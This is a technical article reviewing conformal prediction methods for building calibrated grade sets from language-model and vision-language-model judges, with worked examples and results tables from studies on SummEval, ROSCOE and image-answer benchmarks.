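Under the ranked probability score, grades 3 and 5 enter together, although 5 is three times as probable. Grade 3 enters this early because including it brings the set closer to grades 1 and 2, which have a combined probability of 0.20. Haas and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities are known, sets grown this way are, in expectation, no farther from the human grade than any shortest contiguous set with the same coverage. In their example with probability 0.35 on grade 5, {3, 4, 5} is on average 0.30 grades away from the human grade, compared with 0.74 for the {1, 2, 3} that Ordinal APS passes through.

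For the judge that was torn between 1 and 5, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.04, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.43, all five ranked probability scores lie between 0.21 and 0.26. A threshold above that range gives all five grades, which is what Haas and colleagues want for such a case. A threshold of 0.20 gives an empty set. Thresholds in a narrow band around 0.217 give {3}, the least probable grade. Their theorem states that the set always contains the median, but this holds only if the threshold is at least as high as the median's score. A threshold of 0.25 or more is always high enough. An accurate judge can lead to a lower threshold, and the school should then send answers with empty sets to a teacher.

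Haas and colleagues compared the methods on three image datasets, with 50 random splits into calibration and test images. At α = 0.1, every method in the table had average coverage between 89.7% and 91.7%. The distance columns show how many grades away the correct label was when the set missed it.

| Method | Breast tissue: size | Breast tissue: distance | Retina: size | Retina: distance | Ages: size | Ages: distance |
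|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minus-probability | 1.45 | – | 2.78 | – | 2.56 | – |
| Forced single peak, same score | 1.93 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 1.45 | 2.29 | 1.07 |
| Shortest interval | 1.61 | 1.65 | 2.85 | 1.36 | 2.30 | 1.01 |
| Ranked probability | 1.79 | 1.47 | 3.13 | 1.15 | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Cumulative distribution | 2.59 | 1.57 | 4.41 | 1.35 | 4.36 | 1.07 |

The first row has no distance because the paper computes it only for contiguous sets. The method that allows gaps gives the smallest sets on two datasets, as expected, because its score minimizes set size when the probabilities are correct. On the age data, three contiguous methods give smaller sets.

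The ranked probability score produces slightly larger sets, but its misses are closer to the true grade. Whether that is worthwhile depends on α. Haas and colleagues compare methods with a penalty equal to the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance of a miss. At α = 0.1, the penalties for the ranked probability score and the shortest interval differ by at most about 0.1 on all three datasets, far less than the variation between splits. At α = 0.02 on the breast-tissue images, the penalty is 4.1 for the ranked probability score and 5.4 for the shortest interval, but those splits had fewer than 70 calibration images each, barely enough for 98% coverage.

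### Counting how far off a miss is

All the methods so far count every miss equally when they set the threshold. Xu and colleagues assign each miss a loss and control the average loss instead of the error rate, an approach known as conformal risk control. They propose two kinds of loss. One weights each miss by the human grade, so that missing a severe case can count more than missing a mild one. The other is the distance from the human grade to the nearest grade in the set, divided by K − 1 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

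To set the threshold, the school loosens it until the losses on the n calibration answers add up to at most

(n + 1)α − B,

where B is the largest possible loss. The new answer's loss is unknown, so the formula assumes the worst, just as the proof for ordinary sets counted the new answer as a miss. With a loss of 1 for every miss, twenty answers and α = 0.1, the limit is 21 × 0.1 − 1 = 1.1, which allows one miss and leads back to the 19th score.

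With the distance loss on a five-point scale, a miss by one grade adds 0.25 to the total loss, so the same limit of 1.1 allows four such misses among the twenty answers, but only one miss by four grades. The guarantee is then an expected loss of at most 0.1, or an average distance of at most 0.4 grades. This bound does not guarantee coverage, because sets that missed the human grade by one step 40% of the time would satisfy it.

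A school that chooses this loss therefore needs a much smaller α. To keep the average distance below 0.1 grades, it needs α = 0.025, and the limit is then negative with fewer than 39 graded answers.

Xu and colleagues tested both losses on simulated data, on photographs of faces in 20 age groups, and on retina scans that clinicians had graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. The average loss over 100 trials was close to the limit α wherever the limit affected the sets. On the retina scans, the distance loss was 0.0200 at α = 0.02. It rose no higher than 0.043, even at α = 0.08, because every set had already shrunk to a single grade. The classifier's top grade was off by an average of 0.17 grades, so single-grade sets already met the larger limit.

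For the weighted loss, the sets grow outward from the grade with the highest product of weight and probability. With equal weights, this is Ordinal APS, which Xu and colleagues treat as a special case. Doubling the weight of the two worst retina grades moved the sets slightly toward the severe end. For the distance loss, the sets start at the most probable grade and add the next grade from the side with more total probability outside the set. Ranked probability sets grow the same way but start at the median grade. In the tests, the distance loss pulled the sets toward the middle of the scale, where an extreme miss is impossible.

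### From images to judges

None of the papers that introduced these methods tested a language model; they used classifiers for scans, photographs, sensor data and accident records. Most of the methods are easy to apply to a language model judge, because filling the gap, Ordinal APS, the shortest interval, the ranked probability score and risk control need only the label probabilities. A user can run all five on the same graded answers and compare the sets, as long as the final calibration uses different answers from those used to choose the method. Forcing a single peak requires a new output layer and training, so a school could do it with an open model that it fine-tunes, but not with a model behind an API.

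Some conformal methods return an interval on a continuous scale, such as 2.3 to 4.1, whose ends can fall between grades. Sheng and colleagues, who tested nine conformal methods on ratings from language-model judges, adjust the ends of the interval to fit the ordinal scale and prove that the adjustment never lowers coverage.

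## Judging summaries: prediction sets for language-model judges

Sheng and colleagues extended conformal methods from classifiers to language-model judges. Their main test used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries produced by running 16 summarization systems on the same 100 news articles. Three expert raters graded every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: relevance (whether it keeps the main points), consistency (whether its facts match the article), coherence (whether its sentences fit together) and fluency (whether each sentence is well written). Sheng and colleagues averaged the three raters' grades, so the averaged grade has 13 possible values, from 1 to 5 in steps of a third.

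The judges were GPT-4o mini and two open models, Qwen2.5 72B and a 32B reasoning model from DeepSeek, all from 2024 or early 2025. The team randomly split the summaries in half 30 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other, with α = 0.1. They compared nine conformal methods and repeated the experiment on summaries of dialogues and on ROSCOE, a collection of graded answers to reasoning questions. ROSCOE has four datasets of about 200 answers each, and its human grades are whole numbers.

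### From five logits to an interval

The judges don't always follow the requested format, so Sheng and colleagues look for the rating at the position where it appears most often. In a response with an unusual layout, that position may hold some other word, and the five logits there carry little information about the rating. Coverage still holds because they apply the same rule to calibration and test summaries, but the prediction sets get larger.

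Two of the nine methods, Ordinal APS and Xu and colleagues' weighted risk control, use label probabilities, as before. The other seven predict the human grade by regression. The regressions use logits instead of label probabilities because the five probabilities sum to 1, so the fifth can be calculated from the other four.

The regression method that did best overall was R2CCP, short for regression-to-classification conformal prediction. It works in four steps:

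1. Divide the scale from 1 to 5 into narrow bins, and train a small neural network to predict from the five logits which bin the human grade falls in.
2. Join the bin probabilities with straight lines to get a curve over the whole scale.
3. Read off the height of the curve at the human grade for each calibration summary. The threshold is the height that about 90% of these grades reach.
4. For a new summary, keep every point on the scale where the curve is at least that high.

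The kept points can form separate pieces, such as 1 to 1.35 and 2.02 to 3.1. Sheng and colleagues merge them into one interval, here 1 to 3.1, which cannot reduce coverage.

Steps 3 and 4 are the one-minus-probability method with a curve in place of five probabilities. The important change is in step 1, where the network learns how this judge's logits relate to human grades. If a judge gives a 3 to summaries that the raters grade 4.67, a set built from label probabilities starts at 3 and has to extend up to 4.67. R2CCP learns that such logits correspond to a human grade of 4.67 and places the interval there.

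The interval can also vary less between runs than the judge's own grade. GPT-4o mini and the other judges sometimes grade the same summary differently on two runs. In one example from the paper, a judge gave a summary a 5 and then a 4. Grade 5 had a probability of 64% on the first run and 40% on the second, with nearly all the rest on grade 4. The R2CCP interval was 4.61 to 5 on the first run and 4.63 to 5 on the second.

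### Rounding the interval to valid grades

In the interval from 4.61 to 5, the lower end is not a valid grade. Boundary adjustment moves each end of an interval to the nearest valid grade, so this one becomes 4.67 to 5. Moving an end inward removes no valid grades, and moving it outward adds one, so the adjustment never lowers coverage.

The table gives the results for R2CCP with GPT-4o mini. The last four rows are the ROSCOE datasets.

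| Data | Width before | Coverage before | Width after | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 0.68 | 92.2% |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 2.62 | 92.8% |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 0.91 | 91.0% |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 1.97 | 93.4% |
| CosmosQA | 2.96 | 85.9% | 2.93 | 89.5% |
| DROP | 2.43 | 84.7% | 2.41 | 89.2% |
| e-SNLI | 1.75 | 84.0% | 1.71 | 90.1% |
| GSM8K | 2.15 | 85.1% | 2.09 | 86.9% |

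Rounding raises coverage by one to six points while the width stays the same. The rounded intervals contain more valid grades, but width measures only the distance between the ends. For example, the interval from 3.2 to 4.2 contains three valid averages (3.33, 3.67 and 4). Rounding turns it into 3.33 to 4.33, which has the same width but contains four. When both ends fall at random between valid grades, each one moves outward half the time, so rounding adds one grade per interval on average. This is a large addition to a short interval on ROSCOE, where valid grades are a whole point apart.

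Before rounding, all three judges fell short of 90% coverage on all four ROSCOE datasets, so chance is an unlikely cause. Sheng and colleagues point to the small calibration sets, about 100 answers each, but a small calibration set makes coverage vary more from split to split without lowering its average below 90%. A possible cause, inferred from this pattern, is that the network trained on answers that later helped set the threshold. R2CCP needs training data, and the paper describes only two halves, one for calibration and one for testing. Such reuse would make the nonconformity scores too low and the threshold too strict, most of all on small datasets. Keeping a third batch of graded items for training would avoid this problem with any regression method.

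### The midpoint as a grade

A user who needs a single grade can take the midpoint of the interval. When GPT-4o mini judged fluency, this cut the mean squared error from 3.91 for the judge's stated grade to 0.44. It did little to improve the ranking of the summaries, since the rank correlation with the human grades was 0.33, against 0.32 for the average of the five grades weighted by their label probabilities. Most of the gain comes from removing a constant error, because the judge's fluency grades were nearly two points away from the raters'. Subtracting the judge's average error on some graded summaries would probably give much of the same gain.

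On the reasoning answers, the midpoint was often less accurate than the judge's stated grade. When the prompt told the judge to work out its own answer first, the stated grades of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had a lower mean absolute error than the midpoints on all four datasets. For DeepSeek's model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error was 0.63 for the stated grade and 1.05 for the midpoint. A solution to such a problem tends to be right or wrong, so its grade is likely to be near 5 or near 1. The midpoint of a wide interval is about 3, which is a poor guess in both cases.

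Sheng and colleagues also showed one judge its own interval and asked it to grade again. The judge mostly kept its first grade, even when that grade lay outside the interval, and the error hardly changed. This was partly because it could only answer in whole grades. When allowed to answer in thirds of a grade, it often moved to the nearest end of the interval.

### How a 90% method covered 13.65%

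Ordinal APS with GPT-4o mini covered the human fluency grade for only 13.65% of summaries. The table shows the method's coverage for all three judges, with the average width in brackets. A width of 4 spans the whole scale.

| Judge | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5% (2.28) | 64.8% (1.88) | 13.7% (1.78) | 87.9% (2.36) |
| DeepSeek 32B | 90.1% (2.51) | 90.6% (2.52) | 91.1% (3.76) | 90.0% (2.13) |
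| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.2% (2.86) | 90.6% (3.01) | 45.4% (3.05) | 90.3% (2.75) |

Neither a bad judge nor chance can explain the 13.65%. The guarantee holds for any judge. With 800 calibration and 800 test summaries, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the 13.65% is an average over 30 splits. The paper doesn't explain the figure, so any diagnosis is an inference from its published results.

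The proof requires two conditions. The calibration and test items must be exchangeable, which a random split of one pool ensures. The prediction set must also contain the human grade exactly when that grade's nonconformity score is at most the threshold. The second condition is more doubtful and can fail in several ways.

One possible explanation for the low coverage is that the human grades come in thirds while the sets contain whole grades. No label token stands for 4.67, so the software has to convert it. Suppose it drops the decimals during calibration, treating the grade as a 4, but later checks whether 4.67 lies between the ends of the set. The set {3, 4} would then cover the grade in calibration but miss it in the later check. DeepSeek's 91.1% coverage on the same averaged grades doesn't rule this out, since its sets were nearly the whole scale and would contain 4.67 either way. ROSCOE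 gives better evidence, because its human grades are whole numbers and Ordinal APS with GPT-4o mini still covered only 48% to 74% of them. The averaging therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Missing probabilities are another possible cause, since the short list of tokens an API returns may leave out the human grade. This could affect GPT-4o mini, but it could not explain why Qwen2.5, an open model, reached only 45.4% on fluency.

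The explanation that fits best is that the software stops growing the sets too early. If a judge puts 99.99% of its probability on grades 1 to 3 and the software tries thresholds for the total probability only up to 0.999, the largest set it can return is {1, 2, 3}, which misses a human grade of 5. If the largest set misses the human grade for more than a tenth of the calibration items, none of these thresholds gives 90% coverage. Correct software would then set the threshold to infinity and return all five grades. Weighted risk control grows its sets in a similar way, and it covered 14.6% of the same fluency grades.

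A comparison between two prompts supports this reading. On CosmosQA, Ordinal APS with Qwen2.5 covered 89.4% of the human grades when the prompt asked only for a grade. When the prompt asked the judge to work out its own answer first, coverage on the same answers and human grades fell to 56.0%, and the average width fell from 2.78 to 0.71. Reasoning first probably concentrates the probability on one or two grades. A sound method would have kept 90% coverage and returned larger sets.

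The judges may also have graded fluency on the wrong scale. Qwen2.5's fluency sets had an average width of 3.05, so a typical set left out one grade, yet they missed more than half of the human grades. The missing grade must usually have been 5, because most SummEval summaries are fluent, so the judges put too little probability on the top of the scale. Sheng and colleagues based their prompts on G-Eval, a widely used method for grading text with language models. According to Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, the original G-Eval prompts ask for a grade from 1 to 5 on every criterion except fluency, which is graded from 1 to 3. If the study kept that scale, the judges had no reason to put any probability on 4 or 5. GPT-4o mini's average width of 1.78 would fit sets that mostly ran from 1 to 3. Sheng and colleagues print their relevance prompt, which uses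 1 to 5, but not their fluency prompt.

The paper's written definition of the method doesn't settle the matter because it is circular. It gives a grade a nonconformity score of 1 if the set contains it and 0 otherwise, but the set depends on the threshold, which depends on the scores.

A user can catch errors like these without new data by building sets for the calibration items. With 800 items and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 721st smallest score, so at least 721 of the 800 sets must contain the human grade. If fewer do, the code that scores grades and the code that builds sets are inconsistent.

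### Sets built from the stated grade alone

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, which does without label probabilities, uses the absolute difference between the judge's stated grade and the human grade as the nonconformity score. The study used 30 SummEval articles and 8 systems, or 240 summaries, with the average human grade rounded to a whole number. At α = 0.1, the average set sizes over 20 random splits were:

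| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

Coverage ranged from 92.8% to 100%. It overshoots because distances between whole grades are whole numbers, so many calibration items tie at the threshold.

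The fluency sets are probably wide because the judge's grades are off by a constant amount. If a judge gives a 3 and the raters give a 5, the distance is 2, and a threshold of 2 around a 3 includes all five grades. Adding a fixed correction to the judge's grade before measuring the distance could make these sets much smaller. The study instead attributes them to judges being unable to grade fluency reliably, and suggests that uniformly fluent summaries give them little to base a grade on. But uniform human grades should make sets smaller, since the answer is nearly always the same, and R2CCP gave intervals less than one grade wide for the same criterion and judge. Those short intervals don't prove that the judge grades fluency well. An interval that ignores the judge and spans the usual human grades might be nearly as short, and it makes a useful baseline.

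A larger claim in the study is that the width of the set shows how hard a summary is to grade. But the width follows from the stated grade alone, as in the earlier example with a distance of 1. With a threshold of 2, the sets are:

| Stated grade | Prediction set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | 3 |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 4 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 5 |
| 4 | {2, 3, 4, 5} | 4 |
| 5 | {3, 4, 5} | 3 |

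A plain, average summary and a baffling one both get prediction sets containing all five grades if the judge gives them a 3. The size of the set can still carry some information if judges give middle grades when they are unsure.

The evidence for the claim is a rank correlation of 0.576 between set size and the judge's actual error, pooled over all judges and criteria. Within single criteria the correlation is much weaker: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. Calibration explains most of the difference. Where a judge makes large errors, the threshold is large and every set is wide, so pooling criteria with large and small errors produces a correlation even if set size is unrelated to the error on individual summaries. The four judges also have different thresholds, which can inflate the figures for single criteria. When each judge is taken separately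 on coherence and consistency, the reported correlations range from −0.03 to 0.65, and only Qwen2.5's 0.65 on consistency is above 0.25.

The study also found that different judges tend to give wide sets to the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.38 for fluency, 0.36 for relevance, 0.32 for consistency and 0.10 for coherence. It takes this as a sign that judges find the same summaries hard to grade. But set size follows from the stated grade, so the same result would appear if the judges agreed on the grades, for example that one summary deserves a 5 and another a 3.

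The study advises trusting the judge when the set has at most two grades and considering a human when it has all five. With a threshold of 2, every set has at least three grades, so someone following this advice would never trust the judge. With a threshold of 1, they would trust it only when the stated grade is 1 or 5.

### Whose grade the set covers

Suppose three raters give a summary 2, 4 and 5, and the recorded grade is their average, 3.67. An interval from 3.33 to 4.33 covers the average but leaves out two of the three raters' grades. The coverage guarantee applies to the recorded average, so a 90% interval may contain a particular rater's grade much less than 90% of the time.

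To cover individual raters, a user can calibrate on one randomly chosen rater's grade per summary. The set then contains a randomly chosen rater's grade with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over summaries. These sets have to be larger when raters disagree, no matter how good the judge is. If a summary's raters are equally likely to give a 2, 4 or 5, any set that covers 90% of them has to include all three grades.

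Sheng and colleagues gauge how far raters differ by treating one rater as the judge. They pick one of the three grades at random and build an interval around it to cover the average of all three. On SummEval, these intervals had widths of 0.67 for consistency, 2.0 for coherence, 1.33 for fluency and 2.0 for relevance, compared with 0.62, 2.65, 1.14 and 2.08 for R2CCP with GPT-4o mini. The model therefore predicts the panel's average about as well as one panel member does, except on coherence, where the human intervals were clearly shorter. The human has an advantage because the chosen rater's grade makes up a third of the average, while R2CCP has an advantage because only it learns to correct a constant error. The results also come from a single random split.

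A wide set can mean that the judge's estimate of how raters will grade a summary is unreliable, or that the estimate is reliable and the raters are likely to disagree. More human grades help only in the first case. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with a model that treats the judge's prediction as a few human labels. Suppose a judge predicts that 60% of experts will choose A, 30% B and 10% C, and past data show that its predictions are worth five labels. Lail's model starts with 3, 1.5 and 0.5 imaginary labels for A, B and C. If three real experts all choose B, the totals become 3, 4.5 and 0.5, so the estimated shares are 37.5%, 56.3% and 6.3%.

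The entropy of these shares measures the uncertainty about the next expert's label. It is the sum of the model's expected disagreement among experts and the information another label would give about how experts label the item. An item with 80 labels in the same proportions has the same entropy, but one more label would barely change its shares. Lail therefore sends experts the items for which another label would give the most information.

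Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs could go to experts, choosing those with the most left to learn removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total entropy. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, which is too close to 15.0 for the difference to matter. The judge's own confidence didn't help, because it averaged above 90 out of 100 while the errors in its predicted shares were three times what sampling noise would explain. Lail's method has no coverage guarantee, so it can help decide which summaries to send to raters but can't replace the prediction sets.

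### Intervals from several judges

When three judges each produce a 90% set for the same summary, the union of the sets keeps at least 90% coverage but can be very wide. The intersection is narrower, but it can miss the human grade up to 30% of the time, because each set can miss it 10% of the time. Keeping the grades that appear in at least two of the three sets falls between the two. The expected number of sets that miss the human grade is at most 0.3 per summary, so at least two sets miss it for at most 15% of summaries, and coverage is at least 85%.

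Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, takes a weighted average of the ends of the intervals and then calibrates a second time. For example, if the intervals are 3.0 to 4.0, 3.4 to 4.6 and 4.0 to 5.0, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the averaged interval is 3.32 to 4.38. On a separate set of graded summaries, Liu measures how far the human grade lies outside the averaged interval, counting the distance as negative when the grade is inside. The 90% quantile of these distances is the correction. A correction of 0.2 widens the interval to 3.12 to 4.58.

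The usual proof applies to the second calibration, so the final interval has at least 90% coverage even if every judge's own interval is bad. The weights must be fixed beforehand. They reflect how well each judge has agreed with the others, so a judge that shares a common bias gets a high weight. That can make the intervals wider but doesn't affect the coverage guarantee.

Liu's results don't match the theorem. With one regression method on CosmosQA, the combined intervals covered only 74.0% of human grades before rounding. The three judges alone had 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7%, which average 74.1%. Combining the Ordinal APS intervals for fluency gave 53.3% coverage. Most of the combined results are close to the plain average of the three single-judge results in both width and coverage. Averaging the intervals' endpoints gives an average width, but the second calibration should have raised coverage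 to 90%. Most likely, though this is again an inference, the reported intervals lack the final correction or the code applies it wrongly. The single-judge figures are identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, who calibrated on 50% of the data, while Liu describes using 40%. Liu concludes that several judges are more stable than one, but these results show little beyond the effect of averaging.

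### P-values as weights in a rubric

Some judges check a response against a list of yes-or-no criteria instead of grading it on a scale. The grade is the share of criteria the response meets, so every criterion counts equally, even when the judge is unsure about one. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal p-values to give doubtful verdicts less weight.

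They ask the judge about each criterion in six differently worded prompts and take the majority verdict. The nonconformity score of a verdict, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, is its distance from the share of yes answers. A unanimous verdict scores 0, and a verdict with four of six votes scores 1/3. They compute the scores of the known correct verdicts on a calibration set, then use the p-value of the majority verdict on a new criterion as its weight.

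Suppose that 24 of 99 calibration judgments have scores of at least 1/3. A verdict with four of six votes then gets a weight of (1 + 24)/100, or 0.25, and a unanimous verdict gets (1 + 99)/100, or 1. Two responses each meet three of four criteria, so with equal weights both get a grade of 0.75. If every verdict is unanimous except one yes verdict on the second response, which has only four votes, the first response's grade stays at 0.75 and the second's falls to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69.

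The guarantee limits how often the method gives a correct verdict too little weight. For any α, the probability that a verdict is correct and has a weight of at most α is at most α. This holds because the weight of a correct verdict is the p-value of the true answer, which is at most α with probability at most α. The guarantee applies to the weights before the method rescales them to sum to 1, and it doesn't limit the weight of a wrong verdict. A unanimous verdict always has a score of 0, and every calibration score is at least 0, so the verdict's weight is always 1. A judge that is unanimously wrong about tone on every response will therefore keep full weight on tone, regardless of the calibration data.

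Pan and colleagues report that the weights made three recent models more accurate, as judges, at picking the response people preferred on five benchmarks. Their calibration set has about 2,000 judgments on 200 prompts from a separate collection, and the formal guarantee covers only new judgments from that same source. They argue that the set's wide range of subjects supports exchangeability with the benchmarks, but a wide range doesn't make the two sources alike. The gains in accuracy are still evidence that the weights are useful on the benchmarks.

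## Judging answers about images: coverage by task and by grade

A vision-language model takes in an image as well as text, so it can grade an answer about a chart, a photograph or a web page. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, applied the methods that Sheng and colleagues had tried on summaries to three such judges. (The first author is Divake Kumar, not the Bhawesh Kumar who led the 2023 study of exam questions.)

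The main benchmark has 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of task. A single human rater gave each answer a whole-number grade from 1 to 5. The judges were LLaVA-Critic, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained for grading; Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model from Microsoft; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each matched the human grade on about a third of the answers and came within one grade on 70% to 76%. The researchers split the answers in half at random ten times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other with α = 0.1.

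The table shows the results for LLaVA-Critic. A width of 4 covers the whole scale. The last two columns give results after rounding the ends of the intervals to valid grades.

| Method | How it builds the interval | Coverage | Width | Coverage, rounded | Width, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2CCP | Curve over the scale | 90.0% | 3.05 | 98.1% | 3.60 |
| CHR | Histogram of likely grades | 88.0% | 2.97 | 96.5% | 3.43 |
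| Boosted LCP | Estimates refined by boosting | 86.3% | 3.02 | 97.7% | 3.51 |
| Plain split conformal | Fixed distance around a predicted grade | 89.5% | 3.23 | 99.0% | 3.78 |
| LVD | Distance scaled by local spread | 89.4% | 3.21 | 98.8% | 3.71 |
| Boosted CQR | Quantiles refined by boosting | 87.8% | 3.54 | 99.7% | 3.93 |
| CQR | Low and high quantiles | 99.6% | 3.95 | 100% | 4.00 |
| Asymmetric CQR | Quantiles, each end corrected separately | 99.6% | 3.95 | 100% | 4.00 |
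| Ordinal APS | Grows outward from the top grade | 99.9% | 3.99 | 99.9% | 3.99 |

With about 2,860 answers each for calibration and testing, chance moves measured coverage by only about 0.8 points per split, so it can't explain an average of 86.3%. The paper describes fitting the predictors on the same half of the data used to set the threshold, which makes the threshold too strict.

Users learn very little from these intervals. About 11% of the human grades are 1, so a program that ignored the judge and always returned {2, 3, 4, 5} would cover 88.8% of them with a width of 3. CHR covered 88.0% with a width of 2.97. Comparing widths somewhat favors the fixed set, which contains four grades, because an interval of width 3 that starts between two grades contains only three. Still, the rounded R2CCP intervals ran from 1 to 5 for 68.8% of the answers. Gemini's probabilities were more useful,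 giving R2CCP intervals with a width of 2.85 and 89.8% coverage.

### Why Ordinal APS returned the whole scale

Ordinal APS probably covered 99.9% because some scores tied, since the proof limits average coverage to just over 90% when no scores tie. A grade's score is the total probability in the set once that grade is added, so the last grade added always scores exactly 1.

When LLaVA-Critic's top grade is 4 or 5, grade 1 usually enters the set last, bringing the total probability to 1. Grade 2 usually enters just before it, when the total falls short of 1 only by the probability of grade 1. If that probability is tiny, the software may round the total to 1. The judge gave a 4 or 5 to 37% of the 641 answers that the human graded 1 (about 240) and to about 350 answers that the human graded 2. Together these answers make up 10.3% of the benchmark, which is enough to push the threshold to 1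 and put every grade in every set. The paper doesn't report the scores, so this explanation is an inference from its confusion matrix.

CQR and its asymmetric version are set to cut off 5% of the human grades at each end. But 11% of the grades are 1 and 23% are 5, so the interval has to run from 1 to 5 unless the judge's probabilities rule out 1 or 5.

### Certain and usually wrong

Gemini assigned its top label a probability above 0.99 on 83% of the answers and above 0.999 on 77.4%, but that label matched the human grade on only 32.1%. So on at least 45.3% of the answers, Gemini assigned a wrong grade a probability above 0.999 and the human grade a probability below 0.001.

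With the one-minus-probability score, which Kumar and colleagues did not test, 90% coverage would therefore require a minimum probability below 0.001 for Gemini, and q̂ above 0.999. Suppose the minimum is 0.00001. Here are two invented answers with the same top grade and the same certainty:

| Grade | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.000003 | 0.00004 |
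| 3 | 0.000006 | 0.00006 |
| 4 | 0.00029 | 0.00018 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |

The first answer gets {4, 5} and the second gets all five grades. Differences in the fifth and sixth decimal places decide the sets, so the sets are useful only if the order of these tiny probabilities is informative. There is some evidence that it can be. R2CCP uses the logarithms of the probabilities, which spread such small numbers far apart, and it gave Gemini the narrowest intervals of the three judges even though Gemini was the most overconfident.

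Asking LLaVA-Critic for an analysis before the grade lowered the share of its top probabilities above 0.99 from 51.4% to 25.6% but barely changed its exact agreement with the human rater.

### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling with a divisor above 1 can reduce overconfidence. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, measured its effect on prediction sets for images. They compared the one-minus-probability score with adaptive prediction sets (APS). APS, which Ordinal APS builds on, is a method for unordered labels that adds labels from the most probable down until their probabilities reach a required total. The table gives average set sizes at α = 0.1.

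| Images and network | One-minus-probability, before | After | APS, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 6.34 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.62 | 1.57 | 5.31 | 9.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.13 |

Marginal coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% in every case, because Dabah and Tirer recalculated the threshold after scaling.

A small example shows how the APS sets grow. Suppose the calibration answer that sets the threshold has probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 for grades 1 to 5, and its human grade is 5. Ordinal APS adds grades 3, 4 and 2 before grade 5, which brings the total to 0.95, so the threshold is 0.95. For a new answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.88 and 0.05, grade 4 scores 0.88, grade 5 scores 0.93 and grade 3 scores 0.97, so the set is {4, 5}.

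Halving all the logits lowers the calibration answer's score only to 0.89, which becomes the new threshold. The new answer's top probability drops much further, from 0.88 to 0.59. Grade 5 now scores 0.72, grade 3 scores 0.85 and grade 2 scores 0.94, so the set is {3, 4, 5}. Softening hardly affects the answers that set the threshold, because their probabilities are already spread out, but it greatly affects confident answers, which are the majority.

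Halving the logits would barely change one-minus-probability sets for a judge as overconfident as Gemini. Each probability would become roughly its square root, so the minimum of 0.00001 would rise to about 0.003, and the sets for the two invented answers would stay {4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

Making a model more confident shrinks APS sets only up to a point. In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024), lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 cut one network's average set from 20 labels to 5. At temperatures between 0.12 and 0.2, another network's sets grew again as the temperature fell, and coverage rose above the target. Ordinal APS had the same problems with LLaVA-Critic.

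Coverage suffers when a school changes the temperature and keeps the old threshold. Suppose the minimum probability is 0.12 and an answer has probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 on three grades. Halving the temperature turns these into 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005, and the second grade drops out of the set. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models for this effect on tasks with unordered labels. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.5 with weights stored in 4 bits. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, thresholds from the same settings gave 90.2% coverage. Thresholds from eleven other combinations of temperature and numerical precision gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst.

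Coverage fell less on the other three benchmarks, and for some models it rose. Calibrating under every setting and using the loosest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases but produced larger sets. A provider may change the numerical precision of a hosted judge without notice, so a school that uses one should periodically check coverage on freshly graded answers.

### Coverage within a group

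Conditional coverage asks for the promised rate within a group instead of on average:

P(the set contains the human grade | the answer belongs to the group) ≥ 1 − α

Coverage that holds on average can fail within a group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but might be wrong for every patient under 25. The strictest form of group coverage treats each possible input as its own group. Vovk's theorem shows that no method that returns useful sets can guarantee this.

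Barber and colleagues examined a compromise that requires coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases, without a list of groups fixed in advance. Running the ordinary method at an error rate of α × δ achieves this. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sets may miss only 0.5% of all answers. Even if every miss fell in one group holding 5% of the answers, the sets would still cover 90% of that group. However, 99.5% overall coverage requires larger sets. For numerical outcomes, Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can produce essentially shorter intervals on average.

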